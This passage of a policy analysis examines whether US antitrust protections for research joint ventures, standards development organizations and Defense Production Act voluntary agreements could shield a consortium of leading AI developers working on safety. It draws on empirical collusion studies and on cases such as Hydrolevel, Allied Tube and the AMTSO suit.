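On average, ventures between competitors had no detectable effect on market share, but companies with large networks of competitors lost share. The economists estimated that membership becomes a problem when a company meets more than about 18 percent of its competitors, and 198 of the 678 companies in ventures with competitors exceeded that level. Large groups can also lose money because they are hard to manage, but that explanation is less likely here because companies in medium and large networks of non-competitors gained market share. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion about large networks.

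These results do not prove collusion, partly because companies in ventures were very different from those outside. They spent an average of $144 million a year on research, compared with $2.6 million for the others. The economists tried to correct for this by using companies' earlier patents and size to predict who would join. That helps only if patents and size affect later market share only through venture membership. Patents had no measurable effect on market share in industries without ventures, which supports this assumption, but industries with ventures may work differently.

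A company might also join its rivals' projects because it is already losing customers. Congress passed the Act partly to help manufacturers in that position. The economists controlled for each company's previous market share, but a company that expects trouble can join a venture before its sales fall.

Their industries were also broad, with a median of 34 companies, while a market in an antitrust case might have about ten. The economists argue that this makes their estimates too low, but it also means that some of the "competitors" in a network may have sold quite different products. The estimates are imprecise, too. The 18 percent threshold is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the reported margin of error for ventures without competitors suggests that their gain is less certain than the paper claims.

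### Did ventures lose their appeal when collusion became riskier?

Sovinsky instead used a 1993 change that made the Justice Department's leniency program much more generous. Under the new rules, the first cartel member to confess automatically escaped prosecution if no investigation had begun, and its executives were protected too. The next year the department offered similar protection to individuals who came forward on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

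The new policy made collusion riskier, because any cartel member could now save itself by reporting the others, but it should not have made research less valuable. Sovinsky reasoned that if companies became less willing to join research ventures after the change, some of them had probably been joining in order to collude.

She tested this in three industries with a history of antitrust cases, combining the filings with data on listed companies. The policy change reduced the probability that a company would join a given venture by an average of 41 percent in computers and semiconductors, 34 percent in telecommunications and 33 percent in petroleum. These are relative reductions in small probabilities. In her broadest computer market, for example, a company had about a 1 percent chance of joining a given venture in a given year, and the policy reduced that chance by about 0.3 percentage points.

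The estimated effect in computers and semiconductors ranged from 21 to 90 percent, depending on how Sovinsky defined the market and set up the model. An earlier version of the study, by Sovinsky and Helland, estimated an average drop of 30 percent. The petroleum results were weaker, partly because her data left out the large state-owned producers.

Within the computer industry, the largest effect was among makers of memory chips and microprocessors. Consistent with this, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida later pleaded guilty to fixing memory chip prices and paid more than $732 million in fines. A fifth company, Micron, avoided criminal fines by reporting the cartel. These companies had taken part in research ventures, and Micron belonged to SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers. But this does not show that the ventures caused the price-fixing. A few large companies dominated the industry,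 and such companies have more reason to share research costs and more opportunity to fix prices.

Sovinsky also examined whether a venture's market power mattered. She measured it by adding up the squares of the members' market shares and dividing by the same sum for the whole industry, so a venture that included every company would score 1. In computers, companies had been more likely to join ventures with high scores, and the new policy reduced their interest in those ventures the most. An unrelated event in the mid-1990s would probably not have produced the same pattern. Long-distance telephone companies, however, continued to prefer ventures with high scores after the policy changed, which Sovinsky attributes to the small number of large companies in that market.

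The main difficulty is that the policy applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The internet boom began at about the same time, and telephone companies were still reorganizing after the breakup of AT&T. Sovinsky acknowledges that she could not fully control for such events. But she found that the policy had no significant effect on research spending or patents, and the decline matched the policy's actual dates better than other dates she tried.

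Honest companies may also have reacted to the policy. A lawyer who reads that a cartel member has confessed and that its rivals' executives are going to prison may advise clients to avoid unnecessary meetings with competitors, including research meetings. Fewer companies would then join ventures, even if none had planned to collude. Sovinsky concludes only that the results are "consistent with" ventures serving a collusive purpose, at least in part.

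The two studies lend each other some support, since they used different methods and both found more reason for concern when ventures brought together a large part of an industry. But they are not fully independent, because both rely on largely the same filings and company accounts from the same period. Some registered ventures probably made collusion easier. The studies cannot identify which ones, and they do not show that the Act's protections were responsible, because companies could have formed the same ventures without filing.

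### What the courts have added

*Addamax v. Open Software Foundation* is one of the few well-known lawsuits from this period against a research venture. Several computer makers, including IBM and Hewlett-Packard, had set up the foundation to develop a version of the Unix operating system. Addamax, a small maker of security software, lost a competition to supply the foundation and later left that business. It claimed that the foundation's members had used their combined buying power to force down the price of security software and shut Addamax out.

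A federal appeals court ruled for the foundation in 1998. It did not have to decide whether the members had broken antitrust law, because the trial judge had found that their conduct was not a material cause of Addamax's losses. It also observed that genuine joint ventures are rarely illegal per se, which is close to what the Act guarantees. Eight years later, in *Texaco v. Dagher*, the Supreme Court similarly held that a joint venture that refined and sold gasoline did not commit a per se violation when it set a single price for its two brands.

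These cases suggest that the Act's guarantee of the rule of reason may now matter less than Congress expected, because courts often apply that rule anyway. They provide almost no evidence about detrebling, which matters only after a plaintiff has won.

Cases may be scarce because the Act discouraged plaintiffs by reducing what they could win, because most ventures were harmless, or because the parties settled. Plaintiffs who discover price-fixing also have no reason to sue over the research, because they can still seek treble damages for the price-fixing. A lack of judgments against registered ventures is therefore weak evidence that their members did not collude.

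Duso and colleagues write that antitrust authorities found six oil companies in registered ventures guilty of sharing price information in 1990, but the court decision they cite revived a civil suit that a lower court had dismissed before trial. The decision was not a conviction, and the suit was brought in the 1970s, years before the Act existed.

The lack of cases is a disadvantage for a company deciding whether to join a safety consortium. The law states the conditions for detrebling, but the company's lawyers have little guidance on how strictly a court would compare a venture's conduct with its notification.

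### What this means for a consortium of leading developers

The imagined consortium has five competing members, so each would meet four competitors. To stay below the 18 percent threshold, each member would need at least 23 competitors in its market. Few people would say the market for the most capable AI models has that many. If there were ten developers in all, each member would meet 44 percent of its competitors. The threshold is a rough average from other industries in the 1980s and 1990s, and no court would treat it as a legal limit, but the consortium would be well above it.

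The consortium would also score very high on Sovinsky's measure. If its five members each had 18 percent of the market and ten small companies had 1 percent each, the members would score 0.99 out of 1. In guidelines issued in 2000 and withdrawn in 2024, the antitrust agencies said they would ordinarily not challenge a research collaboration for its effect on innovation if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it. A consortium of nearly all the leading developers might leave fewer than three.

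That is not a reason to assume the members would collude. The studies describe averages, and a consortium that only tests models for dangerous capabilities gives its members less to coordinate than a joint factory does. Its organizers could include universities and independent testing organizations to run the tests. In the study by Duso and colleagues, ventures whose members did not compete with one another gained market share. An outside tester does not remove the risk of collusion, however, if the developers still meet one another.

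Collusion in a frontier AI safety consortium would be hard to detect from market shares. The method depends on outsiders that can expand when members cut back, and there would be few of them. Members that agreed to delay products could also lose customers to those outsiders, and market shares would not show whether the delay was preventing an accident or protecting the members' profits.

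## What does the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act protect, and whom does it leave out?

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extends the research-venture law's three protections to organizations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in writing them. If AI developers joined such an organization to write a safety standard, the organization could limit its damages, but the developers would still face treble damages.

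### The case that alarmed standards organizations

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a boiler safety code, which most states had adopted as law when Hydrolevel began selling a device that shuts off a boiler if the water runs low. McDonnell and Miller had long dominated the market for these devices, and one of its employees was vice chair of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code. McDonnell and Miller's representatives met with the subcommittee's chair and vice chair, and the company then asked the society how the code applied to devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The two officers approved an unfavorable interpretation. McDonnell and Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's device did not comply with the code, and Hydrolevel had to leave the market.

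Hydrolevel sued, and McDonnell and Miller settled before trial, leaving the society as the only defendant. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003), a report on the bill that became the Act, the jury awarded $3.3 million before tripling. The Supreme Court upheld the society's liability in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). It was liable even if it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, because its volunteers had "apparent authority", meaning outsiders had reason to think they spoke for the society. Justice Lewis Powell and two colleagues dissented, warning that treble damages could cripple nonprofit organizations.

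The problem grew after 1995, when Congress told federal agencies to use private standards wherever practicable. Plaintiffs generally cannot bring antitrust claims over standards that the government writes, but the private organizations that took over the work had no such protection. The House Judiciary Committee also cited a suit against ASTM, a standards organization that, at the Environmental Protection Agency's request, had approved new ways to inspect old underground storage tanks. Opponents took part in ASTM's process for six years and then sued. The parties settled in 2002 on secret terms.

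Congress had little evidence that such suits were reducing the supply of standards. It found only that organizations "could be forced to cut back". All three witnesses at the House hearing supported the bill: the president of a standards organization, an official of the institute that accredits such organizations, and a state safety director.

### What counts as standards development

The 2004 Act amended the research-venture law. Like joint ventures, standards development organizations need to file a notification only to limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Implements the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* (2004).

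The Act protects a standards development organization only while it engages in "standards development activity". The U.S. Code defines this as any action the organization takes to develop, promulgate, revise, amend, reissue, interpret or otherwise maintain a voluntary consensus standard. Because the definition includes interpreting a standard, it would cover the reply about Hydrolevel's device. It also includes the organization's intellectual property policies, such as rules about patents that a standard requires companies to use.

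The Act also covers "using such standard in conformity assessment activities", which means checking whether a product, process or service meets the standard, for example through testing or certification. An organization could therefore write a standard for testing AI models and certify models against it under the same protection.

Congress excluded three kinds of conduct:

- exchanges between competitors about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the standard or the conformity assessment reasonably requires them;
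- agreements or other conduct that would allocate a market with a competitor;
- agreements that set or restrain prices.

This list is much shorter than the list of eight exclusions for joint ventures. It omits restrictions on what companies produce or market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a standard that forbids releasing a model.

The Act does not mention group boycotts either. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that disclosure "will not protect activity that encompasses per se violations", which could include some boycotts. But the Act bars courts from treating any covered conduct of a standards organization as illegal per se. A court would probably follow the statute over the committee's report, although a plaintiff could cite the report to argue for a narrower reading.

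### Which organizations qualify

A standards development organization must plan, develop, establish or coordinate voluntary consensus standards, using procedures with five attributes. Congress took these from Circular A-119, a White House directive on how federal agencies use private standards. The 1998 version, which the Act cites, defines only consensus. Congress's own findings help to explain the others, although they do not assign each principle to a particular attribute:

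- openness: the organization notifies everyone it knows the work will affect, lets them take part and gives them ready access to essential information about the standard;
- balance of interests: no single group of interested persons dominates the work;
- due process: participants can express a position and have it considered;
- an appeals process: they can appeal an adverse decision;
- consensus: participants reach substantial agreement on all material points after considering every objection, though they need not be unanimous.

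*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows why a standards organization needs balance as well as openness. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes an electrical code that many local governments adopt, let its members vote on changes at an annual meeting. In 1980 a company proposed that the code allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Group leaders told them when and how to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court let a jury's verdict against the largest steel tubing producer stand and warned against "stacking" a standards organization with people who share an economic interest in restraining competition.

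Contreras (2019) argues in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* that the Act's balance requirement obliges an organization to prevent domination by one group, but not to give every group a fixed share of the seats. Congress's findings support this reading because they refer to domination but not to quotas. The White House's 2016 revision of the circular similarly calls for "meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties", although the Act still refers to the 1998 version.

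Some organizations have stricter balance rules. ASTM requires that users, consumers and people with a general interest together have at least as many votes as producers. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards organizations, traditionally allows no interest category more than one-third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force has no formal balance rule. It argues that such a rule would largely duplicate openness and due process, but the steel companies' success in *Allied Tube* is a reason to doubt this.

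Matthew Topic (2007), in *The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, goes further than Contreras, arguing that Congress meant standards organizations to include consumers. He relies partly on an ANSI official's testimony that consumer groups regularly participated. But Congress did not write a consumer requirement into the definition, and one witness's description of current practice is weak evidence that it intended one. Topic's argument is more persuasive where companies with market power agree not to sell products that fail a standard, because consumers then have no other way to influence the outcome.

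An organization does not need accreditation to qualify. Santariga (2003) reported in *CSB Article Spurs Action to Protect Consortia (H.R. 1086)* that ANSI helped get language into the committee's report so that the bill would not protect only a few government-recognized organizations. But no agency certifies which organizations meet the definition, so an organization may not find out whether it qualifies until someone sues.

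### What an organization must file

A standards organization files much as a joint venture does, but it must file within 90 days of beginning to develop a standard. It gives its name, its principal place of business, and documents showing the nature and scope of the work. It does not have to list its members or report when they change, so an organization that people freely join and leave has less paperwork than a joint venture.

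Topic counted nearly 300 published notices by March 2007, some of which updated earlier filings.

### Why the members keep full liability

Under the U.S. Code, the term "standards development organization" does not include "the parties participating in" it. The Act's guarantee of the rule of reason therefore belongs to the organization alone. Congress then dealt with damages separately. As the amended law from the U.S. Congress provides, the limit on damages does not change the liability of anyone, other than the organization, who meets all three of these conditions:

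- they participate, directly or through an employee or agent, in a standards development activity that violates antitrust law;
- they are not a full-time employee of the organization;
- they are in a line of business that is likely to benefit directly from the activity, or work for someone who is.

An AI developer that sends an engineer to a standards committee would normally meet all three conditions. So would the engineer, even if the developer lent them to the organization for a year, because they would still work for the developer. The organization's full-time staff do not meet the second condition, so the limit can protect them. An unpaid professor with no commercial interest does not meet the third, so the limit may also protect them, but this is less certain because Congress added a general statement that the Act does not alter the antitrust treatment of participants.

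If the Act had existed at the time of *Hydrolevel*, and the society had qualified and filed, it would have owed the $3.3 million loss plus interest and costs. McDonnell and Miller would have faced treble damages of $9.9 million if it had gone to trial and lost.

In the same case, a court would have to apply the rule of reason to the organization but could still find that its members had committed a per se violation. Members will often get the rule of reason anyway, because courts usually apply it to standard-setting even without the Act. Of the two protections members lack, detrebling is therefore the more important.

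A similar exception applies to legal fees, but it covers only participants in an activity that a court finds to be a violation. A developer that defeats a baseless suit might therefore argue that it can recover its fees from the plaintiff. The plaintiff could reply that Congress did not mean to change how the law treats participants.

Congress clearly intended to leave the members out. It found that standards organizations "do not stand to benefit from any antitrust violations" and usually have limited resources to defend themselves. Neither description fits a large company that sells products under the standard. The bill that the House Judiciary Committee approved in May 2003 already preserved full damages for commercial participants, but it did not expressly exclude them from the definition of "standards development organization." Congress added that exclusion before the final vote in June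 2004, along with a provision that participants would remain under the existing legal test, whatever test applied to the organization. Congress probably made these changes to stop members from arguing that an organization can act only through its members, and that a law protecting the organization must therefore protect them too.

### Did Congress protect the wrong party?

The companies that Congress left out provide the experts who do much of the work on standards, and often the money. An organization cannot write a useful technical standard without them. Congress did protect these companies in the research-venture law. Five developers that jointly study how to test a model can limit their damages by filing as a joint venture, but they do not get that limit as members of an organization that turns the results into a standard. This may help explain why MLCommons, the AI benchmarking association,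 files notices that list its members, as a joint venture must.

The main reply is that the companies are also the most likely to cheat. In both *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, a leading manufacturer used a standards organization against a competitor with a new product, and the organization gained nothing. Treble damages discourage this, and a company that might earn millions by excluding a rival needs more discouragement than a nonprofit with a small budget.

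This is a good reason to keep treble damages for companies that manipulate a standard, but Congress did not limit them to manipulation. A developer that honestly supports a standard also owes treble damages if a court later finds the standard anticompetitive. That is a serious disadvantage for a safety consortium, which aims to persuade cautious companies to join. The Act still indirectly helps members that fund the organization, since they would otherwise probably have to help pay its treble damages.

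One could also argue that the organization is the wrong party to protect, because it is best placed to supervise its volunteers and lower damages give it less reason to watch for cheating. The effect is probably small, because the organization still owes the plaintiff's actual loss and legal costs, and $3.3 million would be a heavy penalty for many nonprofits.

### What the courts have said

Courts have said little about which organizations the Act protects. Topic found no case by 2007 on whether a particular organization qualified. The best opportunity to decide the question came in 2018, when NSS Labs, a company that tested cybersecurity products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and three of its members, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. The organization's members included testing companies, but most were software vendors. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had adopted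 a testing standard over the testers' objections and were using it to boycott testers that did not comply. It claimed this was illegal per se.

The organization asked the court to dismiss the per se claims, partly on the ground that the Act guaranteed it the rule of reason. The Justice Department then opposed it in the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), which argued that the organization might lack balance because it had acknowledged that vendors outnumbered testers. The statement treated balance as essential to the other attributes. An appeals process is of little use to members with the same interests, because they have little to disagree about. A 70 percent voting threshold does not guarantee consensus if one group can supply the 70 percent.

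The department also argued that the organization should have to prove that it qualifies, because it knows its own procedures best. The department said it knew of no earlier decision on this question. If courts agree with the department, the Act's guarantee of the rule of reason will work like an affirmative defense, and organizations will often face costly litigation before they can rely on it.

Baron and Larouche (2019) agreed with the department that an organization must have balanced procedures to qualify, but thought the department had interpreted balance too narrowly. Judging balance by counting members is difficult in practice because an industry may have many more vendors than testers, so an organization that anyone can join will probably have more vendors too. The department claimed only that the court needed evidence before deciding, not that having more vendors was enough to disqualify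 the organization.

The court dismissed the case in August 2019 without ruling on the Act. Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, an account by AMTSO's law firm, explains that the standard was voluntary and appeared to promote competition. The court also found that NSS Labs had not alleged market power, and that a vendor majority did not amount to coercion. NSS Labs could have amended its complaint, but it dropped the case that December.

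Schwabe's lawyers wrote that there was little evidence the Act had limited liability as Congress intended, and that it would do little to help organizations if they had to prove at trial that they qualified. The lawyers were defending a client, but the lack of court decisions supports their first point. No court appears to have interpreted the Act's three exclusions either, so an AI standards organization would have to rely mainly on the statute's text.

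### Three possible AI safety bodies

The table applies the definition to a forum that only leading AI developers can join, an established open standards organization with a new AI safety committee, and a private company that certifies models against its own criteria.

| Attribute | Developers-only forum | Open standards organization | Private certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Fails | Meets | Fails |
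| Balance of interests | Fails | Meets, if developers do not dominate the committee | Fails |
| Due process | Could meet for members | Meets | Could meet for customers |
| Appeals process | Could meet for members | Meets | Could meet for customers |
| Consensus | Doubtful | Meets | Fails |
| Likely to qualify? | No | Yes | No |

The developers-only forum has a weaker claim to the Act's protection than the organization that NSS Labs sued, which at least admitted the testers who disagreed with its vendors. The forum could become more open by publishing drafts and inviting comments from customers, researchers and smaller developers, but the leading developers would still make every decision. Written procedures and an appeals panel would not change that. Neither the forum nor its members would have the Act's protection, although a court might still apply the rule of reason under ordinary antitrust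 law.

The open standards organization would probably qualify, but it would need to be careful about who sits on the AI committee. Congress wrote in its findings that no group should dominate "standards development activities", so a balanced organization could still have trouble if developers controlled the committee that wrote the standard. Under ANSI's traditional limit, a committee with five developers would need at least ten members from other groups, such as business customers, insurers, testing laboratories and the public.

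Even that may not be enough if the developers write the drafts. Contreras cites a 1978 study which found that small expert groups, mostly from industry, did much of the detailed work at ASTM while its formal committees met the balance rule. An AI committee would face the same risk, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies it would write standards for. It could reduce the risk by paying independent experts to take part. The organization and its full-time staff would then have a good claim to protection, but the five developers could still face treble damages.

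The private certifier does not qualify for the Act's protection because it writes its criteria without outside participation. It may give customers a fair hearing and let them appeal a failed test, but those procedures cover one model's result, not the content of the standard. Using another organization's standard would not help either, because a company that only certifies products does not develop standards. Ordinary antitrust law is still fairly lenient toward certifiers. Topic explains that refusing to certify a product is not in itself a violation, and that a plaintiff must show discrimination or conduct that is clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable. But a consortium that wants the Act's protection for certification should have a qualifying standards organization do the certifying itself.

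## How does a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act work, and how has it been used?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can give companies a complete defense to antitrust claims, whereas the standards law leaves participating companies exposed to treble damages. For the defense to apply, the government must initiate the companies' agreement, approve its terms and supervise what they do under it. The federal government has used the section for medical supplies in 2020, nuclear fuel in 2025 and munitions in 2026. No court has published a decision on the defense.

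### Why Congress replaced immunity with a defense

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, at President Truman's request, to help the government supply the Korean War. The Act is best known for its compulsory powers, which let the President require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work. In 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act's compulsory powers against Anthropic. Section 708, by contrast, covers voluntary agreements, which companies make with the government's approval and can refuse to join.

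The original section 708 gave companies immunity for anything the President asked them to do under a voluntary agreement. *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020) reports that the government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some with manufacturers of tanks, artillery shells and military trucks.

In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense that companies must prove in court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) quotes a Senate report from that year, which acknowledged that businesses sometimes need protection but called for language that "limits and narrows" it. Companies also had to prove they had acted in good faith until 1991, when Congress dropped that requirement after a House report called it "vague and unreasonably difficult".

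Congress loosened the section again in 2009. Until then, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, agreements had to be for both developing preparedness programs and expanding production beyond essential civilian needs. Now they only have to "help provide for the national defense". An agreement can also last five years before it needs renewal, up from two.

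### How an agreement comes into force

To use section 708, officials need rules on how companies develop and carry out their agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has general rules in Part 332 of Title 44 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In August 2025 the Energy Department issued its own rules, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), which cover only agreements with American nuclear energy companies. The two sets are similar because both follow the statute closely.

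The President must first find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". This is a low bar, because the threat only has to be possible and the President does not have to declare an emergency. The Act also defines national defense broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it includes military programs, energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A shortage of missiles plainly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether section 708 could cover a coordinated pause by AI developers.

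The President can delegate the remaining work to a Senate-confirmed official, such as a cabinet secretary, who becomes the agreement's sponsor. Companies cannot sponsor an agreement themselves, because the defense covers only agreements "initiated by the President", but they can lobby for one. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* advises companies to tell potential sponsors, directly or through a trade association, about conditions that might justify an agreement.

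The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting any company, and needs the Attorney General's permission to begin talks with companies. The sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation only if the President personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary because an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure. Even then, the sponsor needs the Attorney General's permission.

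Under both sets of rules, the sponsor sends the Attorney General a written proposal covering the agreement's purpose, the facts behind the President's finding, the proposed participants and any coordination with other agencies. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair and then approves or rejects the proposal. Toto and colleagues note that this decision has no formal deadline, although the two antitrust agencies promised in 2020 to answer all requests related to COVID-19 within seven days.

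If the Attorney General approves, the companies can meet to develop the agreement. The sponsor or a delegate chairs each meeting, and the Attorney General and the FTC's chair attend or send someone. The sponsor must announce the meeting in the *Federal Register* at least seven days in advance. Anyone with an interest in the matter can submit written views and can normally attend, but the sponsor can close a meeting on grounds that federal open-meetings law allows, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. Every meeting to develop an agreement, whether open or closed, requires a verbatim transcript.

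The finished agreement then needs approval from both its sponsor and the Attorney General. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary to help provide for the national defense, and sends Congress a copy of the agreement. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that its purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The agreement cannot take effect until the Attorney General publishes this finding.

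This test can rule out cooperation that is useful but not necessary. Suppose drug manufacturers want to exchange their inventory figures to locate a shortage. If each could instead send its figures to the government, which would publish only the total, the Attorney General should not approve a direct exchange. It is hard to tell how strictly attorneys general apply the test. Mondaq found no report of an attorney general rejecting a proposed agreement, probably because the agencies work out objections with the sponsor before the final decision.

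A voluntary agreement is often only a framework. The participants then adopt one or more plans of action, which document how they will carry it out. Each plan needs the same certification and finding as the agreement before it takes effect.

### What participants must do afterward

Once an agreement is in force, the participants still cannot meet on their own. The sponsor must call or approve each meeting in advance, and a federal employee must attend. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC may also attend, and the public normally can too, on the same terms as before. The Code of Federal Regulations makes one exception for nuclear companies, which lets a participant meet alone with the sponsor to hand over information if the antitrust agencies promptly receive a copy.

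The participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it. This should make it harder for a few large companies to use an agreement against smaller competitors, although neither the statute nor the Energy Department's rules specify how many companies must take part.

The record-keeping requirements are much stricter than those for a research venture. Nuclear companies must keep, for five years, all minutes, transcripts and other data about carrying out their agreement, including messages to one another and to other companies in the industry. They must also agree in writing to let the sponsor and the antitrust agencies inspect and copy these records. The public can request copies from the agencies, which can withhold classified information, trade secrets and material protected by another law. If a requester believes an agency has wrongly withheld a record,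 the federal district court in Washington can examine it privately and order its release.

These records help a company prove its defense, but a plaintiff can also search them for evidence that the company broke the agreement.

The Attorney General and the FTC's chair monitor whether the participants follow the agreement and whether it harms competition. Either the Attorney General or the sponsor can change or end the agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC's chair. From then on, the defense doesn't cover conduct that the agreement no longer permits, but it still covers what participants did before. A nuclear company can also withdraw by giving the Energy Secretary written notice.

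An agreement expires after five years unless it is ended sooner. To renew it, the sponsor must certify again that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must make a new finding about less anticompetitive alternatives.

### Which lawsuits the defense answers

The defense applies to "any civil or criminal action" under the federal antitrust laws or "any similar law of any State". It therefore covers injunctions and suits by the government, which the research-venture law does not block. The table shows how it applies to claims a participant might face.

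| Claim | Does the antitrust defense apply? |
|---|---|
| Federal prosecution for price-fixing or another antitrust crime | Yes |
| Federal suit by a customer or competitor for treble damages or an injunction | Yes |
| FTC case over unfair methods of competition | Yes |
| Suit under a state antitrust law | Yes |
| Suit under a state consumer protection law, or for unjust enrichment | Disputed |
| Suit for breach of contract | No, but a separate defense may apply |
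| Case under another country's competition law | No |

The disputed claims matter because lawyers who bring class actions often add them to antitrust cases. Toto and colleagues argue that courts should apply the defense to any claim that substitutes for an antitrust claim. Otherwise, plaintiffs could get around an emergency law by relabeling their case. They also argue that federal law overrides state laws that interfere with it.

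The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful that the defense covers state consumer protection claims. In section 708, Congress defined "antitrust laws" to include the FTC's ban on unfair methods of competition but left out its separate ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which most resembles state consumer law. The service also cites litigation over generic drug prices, in which a court let state antitrust and consumer protection claims proceed together. The statute's text supports the service's view for claims that a company deceived its customers. A consumer claim that only repeats a price-fixing allegation is much more like an antitrust claim, so a court might well allow the defense against it.

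Congress specified that only section 708 of the Act creates a defense to antitrust claims. Another section protects companies from damages when they comply with a government order, but they cannot rely on it as a defense to those claims.

### What a company has to prove

The burden of proof is on the company that raises the defense. If it is sued for carrying out an agreement, it must prove all of the following:

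- the President initiated the agreement, and the government approved it under section 708;
- the company complied with section 708 and the rules under it;
- the company acted in accordance with the agreement's terms;
- the agreement or plan of action specified the company's conduct or had a scope that included it;
- the President or a delegate authorized and actively supervised the agreement.

A company that follows the rules can raise the antitrust defense for what it says in an official meeting to develop an agreement. The requirement that conduct fall within an approved agreement does not apply to these negotiations, since the companies don't have one yet. The defense does not cover companies that meet privately, draft an agreement and only then look for a sponsor. Mondaq advises companies not to coordinate in reliance on section 708 until the government has approved an agreement that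 involves them.

Conduct outside the agreement is unprotected because the Attorney General has found only a particular set of activities necessary. Suppose missile manufacturers have an approved plan to share information about a shortage of electronic parts. At an official meeting, their executives compare stocks of those parts. At dinner that evening, they agree on what each company will bid for the next missile contract. The defense can cover the comparison but not the agreement on bids, for which the executives could go to prison.

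A company that goes beyond the agreement loses its antitrust defense only for the conduct outside it. The statute makes the defense available "only if and to the extent that" the conduct falls within the agreement's scope.

The defense is nonetheless all or nothing for any particular claim. In the earlier example, a customer of five competitors proves a loss of $200 million. If the competitors had filed a notification as a research venture, they would owe $232 million, including interest. Under section 708, they would owe nothing if they proved every part of the defense, but $600 million if they failed to prove even one part and the court found a violation. They could reduce this risk by also filing as a research venture, if their work meets the legal definition of one.

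### How much can go wrong?

It is unclear whether a company would lose the defense for misplacing the minutes of one meeting. The 1975 version required the company to have "fully complied" with the section and its rules, while the 1991 version requires only that it "complied". Congress was making the defense easier to use when it changed the wording, so a company could argue that a minor mistake should no longer defeat it. A plaintiff would reply that the requirement still has no exception for small errors.

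The defense also depends on whether "such person" complied, so one company's violation should not deprive the others of theirs. But if the companies meet without a federal employee present, for example, every company that attends has broken the rules.

"Actively supervised" may cause more difficulty, because Congress did not define it. Courts use similar words when deciding whether state regulation protects companies from antitrust law. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state's power to review companies' prices was not enough if officials did not use it. If courts apply the same test to section 708, companies could lose the defense because the sponsor neglected its duties. Companies would therefore want evidence that officials had questioned and approved their actions.

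A plaintiff or prosecutor can also defeat the defense by showing that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The statute puts the burden of proving this on "the person against whom the defense is asserted", which means the plaintiff or prosecutor, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as something companies must disprove.

Toto and colleagues suggest that this exception may cover only conduct that goes beyond the approved agreement and whose sole purpose is to violate antitrust law. That reading would make the exception almost pointless, because conduct beyond the agreement is already unprotected. It makes more sense to apply the exception to companies that use an approved agreement as cover, for example by proposing a data exchange to enforce a secret cartel. No court has decided the question.

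### When cooperation breaks a contract

A company may have to break a contract with a customer to carry out a voluntary agreement. Suppose a manufacturer has agreed to sell a million masks to a chain of hardware stores, but sends them to hospitals instead under an approved plan of action. The antitrust defense would not help the manufacturer if the stores sued for breach of contract.

In 1991, Congress added a separate defense to breach-of-contract claims. It applies in federal and state courts if the breach was "caused predominantly" by action the company took "during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement or plan. A mask manufacturer whose machines had broken down before the plan began would have trouble showing that the plan was the main cause. The company must also do as much as it can to limit the customer's loss, perhaps by helping the customer find masks elsewhere.

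The contract defense is narrower than the antitrust defense because it requires an emergency, a term that section 708 does not define. The President can authorize an agreement without declaring an emergency, so members of a long-term program to expand an industry could have a defense against antitrust claims but remain fully liable to customers whose orders they delayed.

### Does section 708 expire?

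Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but section 708 does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among four provisions exempt from the general expiry date.

That date is now December 11, 2026. Congress moved it from September 30 in a temporary spending law. The new date appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the spending bill became law in early September. A separate House bill would extend the date to September 2031 and add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

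Another lapse is quite possible. Most of the Act expired in October and November 2025 before Congress renewed it. Section 708 remained in force throughout, so the Energy Department kept its authority to work with nuclear companies. Another lapse could still create some uncertainty, because the section that defines national defense does expire. Officials could then make agreements for national defense, but the term would have no current definition in the Act.

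### Three recent uses

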